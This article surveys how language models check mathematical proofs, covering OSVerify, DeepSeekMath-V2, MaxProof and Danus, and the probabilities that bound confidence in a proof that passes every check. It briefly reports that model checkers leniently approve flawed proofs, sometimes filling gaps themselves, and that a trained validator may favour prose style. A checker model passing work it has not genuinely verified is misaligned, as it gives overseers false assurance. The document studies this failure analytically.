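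However, the gain over whole-proof checking is only two proofs in 21, and plain sentence-by-sentence reading produced the same total. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 correctly when asked once to find flaws or gaps. Sun suspects that Gemini's training data included public discussion of these problems, which is plausible but hard to confirm.

The two studies may disagree because false alarms accumulate over the steps of a proof. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and the checker wrongly objects to a sound step 5% of the time. It will then reject 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, of valid proofs, which is about what Mahdavi and colleagues found. If that rate falls to 1% per step, it will reject only 18%. GPT-5.4 is better at reading proofs than gpt-oss-120b, so step-by-step checking may have become worthwhile as models improved, but eleven valid proofs are too few to be confident of this.

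### Propose an error, then test it

Checking smaller pieces produces more objections, both real and false, so the next use for compute is separating the real ones from the false. DeepSeek did this when labeling its training data, by running further checks to confirm reported faults. Nie and colleagues turned the idea into a complete method for checking proofs, OSVerify, published in October 2026.

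They begin with what the checker is for. In their setting, an expert reads every proof that the checker passes, and expert time is limited. The checker should therefore reject as many invalid proofs as possible while rejecting at most a fraction τ of the valid ones:

maximise the share of invalid proofs rejected, subject to the false rejection rate ≤ τ

If *p* is the share of all proofs that are valid, *r* the share of invalid proofs that the checker rejects, and *f* the share of valid proofs that it rejects, the expert has to read on average

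1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *f*))

proofs for every valid one. On a hard problem where one attempt in a hundred succeeds, with *f* at 5%, a checker that rejects 38.4% of the invalid proofs leaves the expert with 65 to read per valid proof. One that rejects 70.4% leaves 32.

This objective strictly limits false rejections, although false acceptances are more dangerous on an open problem. That makes sense only because an expert makes the final judgment. A false acceptance then wastes the expert's time, while a valid proof that the checker rejects may never be seen again. Someone who planned to accept every proof that passed would want to limit false acceptances instead, and would need a different threshold.

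OSVerify uses two agents, which can be the same model with different instructions. The error proposer looks for possible errors, and the error validator decides whether each one is real and serious.

1. A model splits the proof in two at a suitable point, and then splits each half again. At the usual depth of two, this gives up to seven overlapping passages: the whole proof, two halves and four quarters.
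2. For each passage, the proposer sees the problem, the complete proof and the passage. It lists the errors it finds there and explains how each might invalidate the proof.
3. The validator sees the problem, the complete proof and one proposed error. It labels the error as not real, minor or substantial, and repeats this 16 times.
4. The proof's score is the largest share of "substantial" votes that any one error received. If the score reaches a threshold, OSVerify rejects the proof.

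In the faulty proof about prime numbers, for example, the validator only has to decide whether "always a prime" can fail, rather than search for errors. This prompts it to try a few cases.

Like the any-fault rule, the method rejects a proof after one confirmed error, but a vote first filters out false alarms. The vote also answers a narrower question, because it judges a single proposed error rather than the whole proof. Nie and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b's verdicts on whole research-level proofs with its verdicts on single proposed errors, measuring the chance that it ranks a random bad case above a random good one. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure, and the model scored 0.68 for whole proofs and 0.90 for proposed errors. GPT-6 Astra, not a person, decided which proposed errors were substantial, so the comparison is imperfect.

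### What OSVerify caught

Nie and colleagues tested the method on three collections of solutions with known verdicts, and hid the reference solutions from the checker. Putnam100 contains 108 solutions to problems from the Putnam undergraduate competition. Hard2Verify has 200 model-written contest solutions. FirstProof-Eval has 94 solutions to 20 research problems from First Proof. The researchers used older, weaker models to imitate cases where the problem is too hard for the checker to solve.

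The table gives the share of invalid proofs that gpt-oss-120b rejected while rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones. A zero means that the method could meet this limit only by accepting every proof.

| | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote over 16 readings | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

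With GPT-5-mini, OSVerify also beat voting on all three sets, by 82.9% to 58.1%, 85.7% to 82.9% and 60.0% to 42.6%. But about 40% of the invalid proofs still passed on research mathematics, the set closest to open problems.

The 5% limit on false rejections is imprecise because the three sets contain only 50, 37 and 35 valid proofs. It allows two false rejections on Putnam100 and one on each of the others, so changing the verdict on a single valid proof can move the threshold a long way. On Putnam100, OSVerify's 70.4% result varied by about 14 points when the researchers redrew the model's votes.

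In the main comparison, Nie and colleagues also chose each threshold using the test data, which nobody can do with a proof of unknown validity. For a fairer test, they set the thresholds using 100 valid solutions to other Putnam problems, aiming for 5% false rejections. OSVerify then rejected 45 of the 58 invalid proofs in Putnam100 and two of the 50 valid ones. The threshold for voting was so high that it rejected nothing. When they aimed for 10% false rejections, voting caught 17 invalid proofs and OSVerify caught 47. So OSVerify's advantage does not depend on choosing the threshold using the test data, at least for problems as similar as those of one competition.

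The gain from training the validator is harder to interpret. Nie and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on 1,687 proposed errors, rewarding it for telling substantial errors from the rest. Training raised the rejection rate by 19 points on Putnam100 and four points on FirstProof-Eval, but lowered it by one and a half points on Hard2Verify. They say there was little room to improve on Hard2Verify because the untrained validator already confirmed nearly everything the proposer found.

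The gain on Putnam100 may also come from writing style. All the valid proofs in Putnam100 are official solutions, and models wrote all the invalid ones, so a validator could score well by favoring concise human prose over a model's. More than half of the training examples came from the same Putnam collection, so the validator could have learned to do this. In Hard2Verify, models wrote both the valid and the invalid proofs, so this preference wouldn't help, and the gain disappears. This doesn't prove that the validator learned style, but the 62.3% on research problems is a safer guide to its ability than the 89.6%.

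### Where the computation goes

OSVerify has two settings that use more computation. One splits the proof more finely, which helps the proposer find more errors, and most of the benefit comes by depth two. Many Putnam solutions are too short to split further, but the longer research proofs leave more room to do so.

More votes per proposed error improve the validator's results, mainly when the limit on false rejections is strict. With a limit of 10%, a few votes are usually enough. When Nie and colleagues allowed no false rejections on FirstProof-Eval, going from 10 votes to 30 raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 38.7% to 56.5% with gpt-oss-120b, and from 13.6% to 52.3% with GPT-5-mini. A strict limit puts the threshold close to a unanimous vote, where a few stray votes can change the result. Extra votes only give a more accurate estimate of the validator's average verdict, so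 this gain must level off too.

On Hard2Verify, the whole procedure used about 187,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per proof, including both what the model read and what it wrote. About half went to validation, and the rest to splitting the proof and proposing errors. The proposer suggested between three and four possible errors per proof on average, and the validator judged each one 16 times.

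OSVerify still outperforms voting on the same budget. At about 128,000 tokens per proof on Putnam100, the best voting setting rejected 41.4% of the invalid proofs, the best OSVerify setting 86.2%, and the best setting with a trained validator 94.8%. Each best setting was chosen after the results were known, which inflates all three figures, but the gap between voting and OSVerify is too wide for this to explain.

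The validator can also test errors that other methods find. Pseudo-formalization rewrites a proof as self-contained blocks and checks each block separately. On Hard2Verify, with false rejections held to 5%, it rejected 89.6% of the invalid proofs when Nie and colleagues combined its verdicts by voting, and 94.4% when they added OSVerify's validation. That is ten percentage points more than OSVerify rejected with its own proposer. Extra validator votes cannot catch an error that no proposer has raised, so a better search for errors could still help considerably.

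### Choosing among many proofs

On a hard problem, a laboratory will usually generate many proofs and use the checker to find the best one. This is easier in one respect than checking a single proof, because the checker only has to rank them. But the best of 256 proofs may still be wrong, and the laboratory can't tell from the ranking whether it is.

For problems with numerical answers, Shi and Jin combined the checker's verdicts with the popularity of each answer. They generated *N* solutions, checked each *M* times, and chose the answer *a* with the highest value of

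*r*(*a*) − α ln(*NM*) / (*N*ₐ*M* + 1)

Here *r*(*a*) is the average verdict on the solutions that give the answer *a*, *N*ₐ is the number of those solutions, and α sets how heavily to penalise answers with little evidence. On the 2025 AIME, a solver that scored 54.2% on its own reached 70.0% with 16 times the computation and 83.3% with more. Shi and Jin call this rule pessimistic verification, but Huang and colleagues use that name for rejecting on any fault. The rule is of little use for proofs, because attempts to prove the same theorem cannot be grouped by their final answers.

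A model can choose among proofs by comparing them directly. In a knockout tournament, it compares two at a time and the loser drops out, so choosing one of 256 proofs takes 255 comparisons. Comparing every pair is more reliable but takes 32,640 comparisons. Judging each proof separately 32 times takes 8,192 calls to the model. Mahdavi and colleagues found that neither comparing all pairs nor repeated judging was clearly better. The results varied with the model and the test set, and one test set had only 29 problems.

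They therefore combined a method that uses little compute with a more careful one. A knockout tournament cuts the field to a few finalists, and the model then judges each finalist many times and picks the one with the highest average score. Cutting 256 proofs to 16 takes 240 comparisons, and judging each finalist 32 times adds 512 calls. The total is 752 calls, less than a tenth of the 8,192 needed to judge all 256 proofs 32 times each.

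In a preliminary test, Mahdavi and colleagues used these settings on one problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad that gpt-oss-120b could barely solve. The combined method selected a correct proof half the time, while a plain tournament without the extra computation never did. On the 2025 AIME, the combined method chose the right answer to every problem in all eight runs. The AIME result is more reliable, but it concerns final answers, which are easier to compare than proofs.

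### Half a million calls for one problem

Checks can do more than select a finished proof. They can also tell the generator what to repair. DeepSeekMath-V2 uses both on its hardest problems, with one model as generator and checker. Shao and colleagues describe the search as follows:

1. The model writes 64 proofs and produces 64 analyses of each.
2. The search keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores.
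3. It pairs each of these with eight of its analyses, chosen at random but with priority for those that report a fault.
4. For each pair, the model writes a repaired proof, which joins the pool.
5. The search repeats steps 2 to 4 for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passes all 64 of its checks.

The number of model calls grows quickly, assuming every repaired proof also gets 64 analyses, all 16 rounds come after the initial batch, and no proof passes early.

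| | Proofs written | Analyses | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial batch | 64 | 64 × 64 = 4,096 | 4,160 |
| Each round | 64 × 8 = 512 | 512 × 64 = 32,768 | 33,280 |
| Initial batch and 16 rounds | 8,256 | 528,384 | 536,640 |

The hardest problems could each take more than half a million calls, over 98% of them for checking. An easy problem, where one of the first 64 proofs passes every check, would take 4,160 calls.

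With this search, the model fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four of six at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant. These are excellent results for an openly available 2025 model, but they do not show how much checking contributed, because Shao and colleagues increased the number of proofs and the number of checks together. A search that writes thousands of proofs might do well with far fewer checks of each.

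Huang and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the checker. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro the same six olympiad problems and had it repair its proofs until they passed, changing only the method of checking. They marked the final proofs themselves, out of 42 points.

| Method of checking | Score | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| None, one attempt at each problem | 13 | 129,000 |
| Whole proof read 12 times, reject on any fault | 17 | 1,310,000 |
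| Whole proof, then halves, then smaller pieces | 22 | 985,000 |

The progressive method gained more points than repeated reading and cost a quarter less. However, two problems stayed at zero under every method, and on another the repairs made the proof worse, lowering its score from six to four. The test covered only six problems, with one run of each method, so the difference between 17 and 22 could partly be luck. But the result agrees with the tests on graded proofs, where checking the parts closely also did better than rereading the whole proof.

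### A smaller search

MaxProof, the search that MiniMax built around its M3 model, spends far less on each proof. Chen and colleagues designed it like an evolutionary algorithm, in which the best members of a population produce the next generation. In a typical run:

1. M3 writes 32 proofs, checks each four times, and summarises each proof's idea and main weakness in a sentence.
2. The search selects four promising proofs that differ from one another.
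3. M3 produces two new versions of each. One repairs the reported faults and keeps the rest, and the other starts again from a new direction. Both versions draw on the summaries of other attempts.
4. M3 checks the new proofs in the same way, and the search continues for up to ten rounds.
5. The search stops early if at least two proofs have passed all four of their checks.
6. The best proofs enter a knockout tournament, with three votes on each comparison.

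M3 produces both a repaired version and a fresh version of each proof, which helps it avoid repairing a hopeless approach for ten rounds or discarding a proof that needed only one more line.

A full ten-round run of MaxProof takes about 680 calls per problem, counting one for each summary and assuming that four proofs reach the tournament. That is about 1/800 of DeepSeek's maximum, although the calls may differ in length. With only four checks per proof, a bad proof can easily pass them all by luck, so MaxProof waits for two successful proofs before it stops. This protects against a chance oversight, but less well against an error that both proofs share.

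One of the measures that took the least extra compute was a change in the instructions. Chen and colleagues had the checker separate what the proof states from what the checker has inferred, so that it would not complete an unfinished argument and then approve its own work. Naik and colleagues had found that models passed some contest proofs in this way. MiniMax lists the change among the most valuable in practice, but gives no figure for its effect.

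*Generate, Critique, Repair*, by Engineer's Codex, reports that MaxProof raised M3's score from 27 points to 35 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and from 26 to 36 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, both out of 42. This gain also combines the effects of more attempts, more checks and more repairs. According to MiniMax's own records of the search, on some problems the tournament that selected the final proof passed over a better one in the pool.

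The 35 points and DeepSeek's 83.3% both match the score that, according to Liu, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached at the same olympiad in July 2025. Within a few months, openly available models could reach a score that only two leading laboratories had been able to reach that summer. Chen and colleagues note that smaller specialised models have since become strong contestants too. Meanwhile, the leading systems have been applied to problems without a marking scheme. Liu's timeline for 2026 runs from minor questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős in January to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, which its discoverer released as a Lean formalisation of about 17 million lines.

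## How sure can one be of a proof that passes every check?

A search may end with a proof that has passed every check, but the number of checks only partly determines how much confidence the proof deserves. It also matters how many of the candidate proofs were valid in the first place, and how many errors the checker is unable to see. A simple model needs three numbers:

- *p*, the share of candidate proofs that are valid
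- *b*, the share of invalid proofs whose error lies in a blind spot, so that the checker never sees it
- *a*, the chance that one check passes any other invalid proof

Suppose for now that valid proofs always pass and that repeated checks of the same proof are independent. Consider 10,000 candidate proofs with *p* = 0.05, *b* = 0.02 and *a* = 0.3. Of these, 500 are valid. Of the 9,500 invalid proofs, 190 have an error in a blind spot and 9,310 have an error the checker can detect. The first check passes all 500 valid proofs, all 190 with blind-spot errors and about 2,793 of the rest. After eight checks, on average fewer than one of the 9,310 proofs with detectable errors remains. About 691 proofs have passed every check, and 500 of them, or 72%, are valid.

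Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives the general result:

confidence after *n* passes = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(*b* + (1 − *b*)*a*ⁿ))

| Checks passed | Confidence with no blind spot (*b* = 0) | Confidence with *b* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 15% | 14% |
| 2 | 37% | 33% |
| 4 | 87% | 65% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 72.4% |
| 64 | almost 100% | 72.5% |

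As *n* grows, *a*ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the confidence approaches a ceiling of *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*b*). The odds that a proof is valid start at 1 to 19, and passing every check can multiply them by at most 1/*b*. Here 1/*b* is 50, so the odds can reach at most 50 to 19, a probability of 72.5%. For a ceiling of 99%, the checker could be blind to at most about one invalid proof in 1,900.

The ceiling also depends heavily on *p*. With the same checker, it is 98% if half the candidates are valid and 34% if one in a hundred is. On an open problem, nobody knows *p*. If the conjecture is false, or if a proof exists but the generator cannot produce it, *p* is 0 and the confidence stays at 0 after any number of passes. If *p* is thought equally likely to be 0.05 or 0, the right value to use is the average, 0.025, which lowers the ceiling from 72% to 56%.

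The weakest assumption is that the checks are independent. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a theoretical study of imperfect checkers, rejects it for repeated checks of the same candidate and gives each candidate its own probability of passing. The formula above is a crude version of this model, in which an invalid proof passes each check with probability either *a* or 1. Real errors will often fall somewhere in between. Suppose the checker notices each of the 190 most elusive errors in 5% of its readings instead of never. Eight passes then give a confidence of 80%, not far from the earlier 72%, but 64 passes give 99%. A long run of checks is therefore worthwhile if the checker occasionally notices the most elusive errors, but nearly useless if it never does. The first few passes give little indication of which is the case.

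### The cost of demanding unanimity

Valid proofs do not always pass every check. If a valid proof passes each check independently with probability 0.99, it passes 64 in a row with probability 0.99⁶⁴, or about 53%. At 0.95 per check, that falls below 4%. DeepSeekMath-V2 stops early only when a proof has passed all 64 checks, but it writes so many proofs that it can lose some valid ones. Losing a valid proof is more serious on an open problem, where a search may find only one.

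Passing more checks can even lower confidence in a proof. If each check has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm about a valid proof, *p* × 0.99ⁿ replaces *p* in the formula wherever it stands for valid proofs that pass. With *b* = 0.02, confidence then peaks at 71% after seven checks and falls to 58% after 64, because false alarms eliminate more valid proofs while every proof with invisible errors still passes. This assumes that the checker never raises false alarms about proofs with invisible errors. If it raises them as often as it does for valid proofs, confidence settles near 72%, but 64 checks still reject almost half of the valid proofs.

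Allowing up to two objections in 64 checks would save most of the valid proofs that unanimity rejects. If the false-alarm rate is 1%, about 97% of valid proofs would pass. An invalid proof whose error the checker notices in 30% of its readings (*a* = 0.3) would have practically no chance of passing. But if the checker notices the error in only 5% of its readings, the proof has a 37% chance of passing, compared with 4% under unanimity. Unanimity is therefore useful mainly against errors that the checker rarely notices. Examining the few objections to see whether they are real, as propose-and-validate checking does, uses the information better than either counting rule.

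### Seven passes and no valid proof

The 48 invalid olympiad proofs provide a small test of this model. GPT-5 correctly rejected 41 of them, or 85%, but the seven it accepted were all invalid. Mahdavi and colleagues report that leading models score above 90% on a standard set of graded contest proofs. Someone who took that score as the chance that an accepted proof is valid would have been badly misled here, because no proof in this sample was valid (*p* = 0).

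The failure of voting is evidence about *a* and *b*. If GPT-5 had an independent 7-in-48 chance of passing any of these proofs at each reading, a majority of five readings would pass only about one of the 48. Mahdavi and colleagues don't report how many proofs passed the vote, but since voting did not help, GPT-5 probably kept approving the same ones. The errors in those proofs need not be true blind spots, which GPT-5 would miss at every reading. A proof with a 60% chance of passing each reading will usually win a vote of five, but it has only an 8% chance of passing all five. The test therefore doesn't show how GPT-5 would have done under a stricter rule.

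The proofs were written by gpt-oss-120b, so GPT-5 was not simply overlooking its own errors. They came from various search methods, some of which also use gpt-oss-120b to pick the best proof, so GPT-5 probably saw some wrong proofs that had already been chosen over many others.

### More attempts, more convincing mistakes

Generating more proofs raises the chance that one is valid, but it also gives the checker more chances to accept a wrong one. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that most studies of choosing the best of many attempts assume an accurate checker, which is rarely available.

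Suppose one attempt in a thousand at some problem is valid. The checker accepts every valid proof and 2% of the invalid ones, and further checks do not change its verdicts. The laboratory then announces one of the accepted proofs, chosen at random.

| Proofs written | At least one is valid | At least one wrong proof passes | The announced proof is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 18% | 0.9% |
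| 100 | 9.5% | 87% | 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 63% | almost 100% | 4.8% |

With ten proofs, the checker does nearly as well as a perfect one. With a thousand, the search will probably have found a valid proof, but it will be among about 20 wrong ones that also passed. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves that, in general, an imperfect checker lowers the chance of success by at most the number of attempts times its average false-acceptance rate, compared with a checker that never accepts a wrong proof. Small searches therefore lose little, but in large ones, further attempts eventually stop improving the chance of success.

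Whether more checks help depends on why wrong proofs pass. If they pass by luck, a few more checks solve the problem. Among 8,000 wrong proofs that each pass a check with probability 0.3, the chance that at least one passes eight checks in a row is about 40%. With 12 checks it is under half a percent, and each tenfold increase in the number of proofs requires only about two more checks. If wrong proofs pass because the checker has a blind spot, repeating the check doesn't catch them, and their number grows in proportion to the number of attempts.

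*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied the same effect in computer programs. Models wrote solutions to each programming task until one passed the supplied tests, and the researchers then used a larger, hidden set of tests to judge whether it was correct. Rerunning the supplied tests gives the same result, so every false acceptance here is a blind spot. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the supplied tests but failed the hidden ones. Even with unlimited attempts, some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general-purpose model at the time.

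Stroebl and colleagues also found that accepted programs were more likely to be wrong if they came after many failed attempts. This is surprising at first, since each attempt is independent of the last. The explanation is that a model soon solves the easy tasks, so the ones that still need attempts are mostly hard. Their mathematical model divides tasks into easy and hard, and raises the probability that a task is hard after each rejection. They measured the following values for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta:

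- 58% of tasks are easy, and the model solves these 87% of the time.
- 42% are hard, and it solves these 13% of the time.
- The tests accept every correct program and 25% of the wrong ones.

With these values, a program that passes is correct 84% of the time on the first attempt, 58% on the second and 42% on the third. The figure eventually falls to 37%, the rate for hard tasks alone. Similarly, a proof that passes on the five-hundredth attempt deserves less confidence than one that passes on the first, because 499 failures are evidence that the problem is hard and *p* is low.

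This can make it worthwhile to stop early even when computation is free. When the harm from a wrong program was set at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models that Stroebl and colleagues compared in detail. At ten times the benefit, the best limit for almost all models was zero. These exact limits should not be applied to proofs, because the models are old, the tasks were short programs, and the share of wrong acceptances rose much more slowly for some models than for others. But the ceiling follows from the arithmetic, so it applies to any task.

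The evidence from mathematics is less dramatic. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had models write up to 256 solutions to problems with known answers. A scoring model chose one solution, and people read the reasoning in it. More attempts raised both the share of chosen solutions with a right answer and the share that also had sound reasoning. But some chosen solutions still had right answers with bad reasoning, and the gap between the two shares was wider on harder problems. The models tested predate the ones trained to reason at length.

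Searches commonly select and repair proofs, and both steps make the surviving mistakes more convincing. Picking the proof with the highest score favours proofs that the checker has overrated, and the largest overestimate tends to grow with the number of candidates. During repair, the generator corrects the faults that the checker reports, so any remaining errors are ones that the checker did not report or that the repairs introduced unnoticed. Even if only 2% of first drafts have an error that the checker cannot detect, the share among invalid proofs that have survived ten rounds of repair may be much higher. The value of *b* in the formula should therefore be measured on proofs from the end of the search, because a test on first drafts will tend to underestimate it.

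There is also evidence for larger searches. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) reports that generating many answers and having the model check them "scales remarkably well", partly because comparing answers helps the model locate errors. Comparison helps when the answers disagree, since at least one must be wrong and the differences show where to look. It helps less with proofs of a single theorem, which all have the same conclusion, and not at all with an error that every candidate shares.

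### A theorem that rests on 499 facts

Long proofs raise a further difficulty, because the conclusion depends on many steps that the checker accepted one at a time. Danus, a system developed mainly at Peking University, builds proofs this way (Liu, Gao and colleagues, *Danus*, 2026). A main agent plans the work and assigns small claims to several workers. Each worker writes a proof of its claim and submits it to the checker, which starts each time with a fresh context. If the checker rejects the proof, the worker revises and resubmits it. Once the proof passes, the claim becomes a "fact" and enters a shared graph, linked to the earlier facts its proof uses. Other workers can then rely on the fact without proving it again.

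The largest published run concerned matroids, combinatorial structures that generalise linear independence. In about five days, seven workers produced 3,157 facts, in chains of dependence up to 54 long. Liu, a member of the Danus team, says the main theorem needs 499 of them. *Tangent classes of matroids and wonderful compactifications* (Cheng and Liu, 2026), the paper that Danus wrote from this run, gives 664. That count includes the facts behind an earlier, weaker version of the theorem, which may explain the difference.

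If each fact has the same chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance that all of them hold is as follows.

| Chance that a fact is false | All 499 hold | All 664 hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 61% | 51% |
| 0.01% | 95% | 94% |

A checker that is right about 99% of the facts it accepts would be useless here, because being 99% sure of all 499 facts requires an error rate of about one in 50,000.

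Breaking a proof into small claims makes each one easier to prove, so *p* is much higher than for a complete proof of an open problem. Suppose that 90% of the submitted claims have valid proofs, and that the checker misses 2% of the errors in the others no matter how many times it runs. Many checks would then bring the confidence in each accepted fact to 99.8%, but the chance that all 499 facts have valid proofs would be only 33%.

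Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the checker's precision "the load-bearing assumption of the architecture". Liu adds that if a system produces claims faster than it can check them properly, false lemmas pile up in the graph and can ruin the run. The workers also resubmit each claim until it passes, so every fact in the graph is the result of a small search for a version that an imperfect checker will accept.

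### What independence assumes

The calculation assumes that errors in different facts are independent. In practice, errors will cluster, because workers use the same model, read the same papers and may misunderstand the same definition. Suppose the 499 facts fall into 50 groups, and the facts in each group are either all true or all false. If each fact still has a 0.1% chance of error, the chance that all are true rises from 61% to 95%. Assuming independence therefore underestimates the reliability of a long proof, though it overestimates that of repeated checks of one proof.

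Another Danus run shows how such a cluster arises. The system had produced a proof of a conjecture about singularities, points where a geometric object is not smooth. Human experts then found a gap in the manuscript. Mathematicians use the term "nilpotent" in different ways, and one of Danus's references defined it incorrectly. The checker takes cited references to be correct, so checking the same proof again would not have revealed the error. The repair removed 23 facts.

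When someone finds that a fact is wrong, Danus revokes it along with every fact that depends on it, directly or indirectly. After that happened in the singularity run, 687 facts remained, and Danus found a correct reference and rebuilt the proof. Without the record of dependencies, someone would have had to reread the whole argument to see what the wrong definition had affected.

Revocation limits the damage only from false facts that a later review finds. If the review finds nine out of ten, and the repairs add no new errors, an error rate of 0.1% per fact falls to 0.01%, and the chance that all 499 facts are true rises from 61% to 95%. If the review uses the same checker with the same blind spots, it may find none.

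A theorem can be true even if its proof uses a false fact, and a fact with an invalid proof can still be true. Cheng and Liu checked the matroid paper and found it correct except for one lemma, which Danus had treated as proved without a valid argument. The lemma is true and has a short proof. Cheng had also proved the main results independently, in a paper that the researchers withheld from Danus. Cheng and Liu report that 229 of the unused facts in the graph belong to alternative proofs, kept as cross-checks. A result with two proofs is still proved if one contains an error, as long as the other doesn't contain the same error.

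The true error rate in the graph is hard to establish. Liu and colleagues observed a handful of checker errors in their six case studies, most due to faulty references, and needed revocation only once. But the experts checked the finished papers, not every fact in the graphs. In the matroid run, 629 of the 664 supporting facts do not appear in the paper as separate statements. The experts' approval is strong evidence for the theorem, but much weaker evidence that the checker's error rate is below one in a thousand.

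A paper can also be incorrect even when the facts it is built from are correct. When the main agent turns the graph into readable prose, it compresses several facts into one sentence or joins results whose statements do not quite match. Liu and colleagues found that this introduced errors at a far higher rate than in the graph. Danus therefore sends the finished manuscript back to the checker. In one run, the first draft misstated a key lemma, although the facts supporting it were correct. The checker rejected the draft, and the system corrected it without human help.

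## Does a model overlook its own errors more than other models' errors?

The ceiling on confidence depends on *b*, the share of invalid proofs whose errors the checker never detects. If a model is more likely to miss its own errors than other models' errors, *b* will be higher in self-checking than a test on other models' proofs would suggest. When 5% of the candidates are valid, raising *b* from 2% to 6% lowers the ceiling from 72% to 47%.

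A model that passes many of its own invalid proofs doesn't necessarily have a special weakness for them. There are three possible explanations:

- Leniency: the checker passes many invalid proofs, whoever wrote them.
- Difficulty: the generator's errors are hard for any checker to see.
- Own-error blindness: the checker misses errors in its own work that it would notice in comparable work by another model.

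Suppose model A accepts 40% of its own invalid proofs, and models A and B also check each other's invalid proofs. The table uses made-up figures to show what each explanation would predict.

| | A checks A | A checks B | B checks A | B checks B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is lenient | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| A's errors are hard to see | 40% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Both are blind to their own errors | 40% | 20% | 20% | 40% |

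If model A checks only its own proofs and misses many errors, it may be a lenient checker, its errors may be hard to find, or it may overlook them because they are its own. If A also checks model B's proofs and misses fewer errors there, leniency alone can't explain the difference, but either of the other two explanations still can. To tell those two apart, B has to check A's proofs too, which shows whether another model also misses A's errors. The experiment therefore needs every model to check every model's errors without being told which model wrote each proof.

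### Leniency and subtle errors

Some models are certainly lenient when they check proofs. Kong and colleagues gave all their checkers the same proofs, so the difficulty of the proofs can't explain why Claude Opus 4.8 accepted more than twice as many invalid ones as GPT-5.5. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which compares human and model graders on university-level proofs, describes one form of leniency, where a model may correctly identify a fatal error and still give the proof generous partial credit.

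*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured leniency step by step. Three leading models of 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote solutions to 80 recent olympiad-level problems. Mathematical experts spent over 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions. They marked 780 steps wrong because each contained a mistake, lacked a needed justification or rested on an earlier mistake.

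When 29 models judged these steps, the weak ones failed mainly by accepting nearly everything. The averages that Pandit and colleagues report imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted about 22% of the wrong steps, Claude Sonnet 4 about 56%, and Meta's older Llama 3.3 70B about 90%. In one solution, Gemini had shown that an equality held at a single point and then used it as if it held everywhere. A model from ByteDance accepted the step without mentioning the error. Checkers this lenient will miss most of their own errors too, even if they judge their own work no differently from other models' work.

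The three models that wrote the solutions also judged their own and each other's. Gemini caught a smaller share of wrong steps in its own solutions than in the other models' solutions. Pandit and colleagues connect this result to earlier work on models' difficulty in correcting themselves. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, and all three models, including Claude, caught Claude's errors most easily. With only three models compared, Gemini's errors could simply be hard to catch.

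In a larger comparison, *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models each solved problems and checked the solutions of all 15. The mathematical part used 2,347 problems with known answers. To compare error detection fairly, the researchers counted only problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once. The checker Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by the small Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the other checkers were also worse at detecting stronger generators' errors.

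Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the kind of error. Weak generators contradict themselves or make other obvious mistakes. Strong ones may miss a case early on and then reason consistently, so each later step looks right. Another model classified the errors in a large sample, and there were fewer obvious ones as the generators improved. The finding is unwelcome for work on open problems, since laboratories will naturally use their strongest generator.

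### Comparing a model's own work with others'

Several studies have found that models are worse at judging their own work than other models' work, but most don't establish why. In *RiddleBench* (2025), a test built on logic puzzles, the reasoning model QwQ 32B flagged 44.1% of another model's flawed solutions and 17.3% of its own. Because QwQ 32B was the only checker, we can't tell whether the other model's errors were easier to spot.

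Proofs provide better evidence. Dekoninck and colleagues found that every model they tested as a judge, except Qwen3-235B-A22B, was less accurate on its own proofs than on those of other models. Differences in how hard the proofs are to judge are unlikely to explain this alone. If some models' proofs are harder to judge than average, others must be easier, and the models that wrote the easier ones should be more accurate on their own work. But accuracy counts both flawed proofs accepted and valid proofs rejected, and the proportion of valid proofs differs between models. The result therefore suggests that models overlook their own errors more than other models' errors, but doesn't measure this directly.

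Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had models judge their own solutions, those of other models in the same family (such as other sizes of Qwen3) and those of models from different families, across nine sets of problems with known answers. Checkers that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Differences in difficulty could explain a good part of this pattern, even if models don't get worse at noticing their own errors as they improve. A better solver's own errors are subtler, whereas the errors from other families stay much the same whichever model checks them.

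Lu and colleagues also measured how much checking would improve final answers, and found that self-checking helped least. They suggest that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have already checked their work by the time they finish. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

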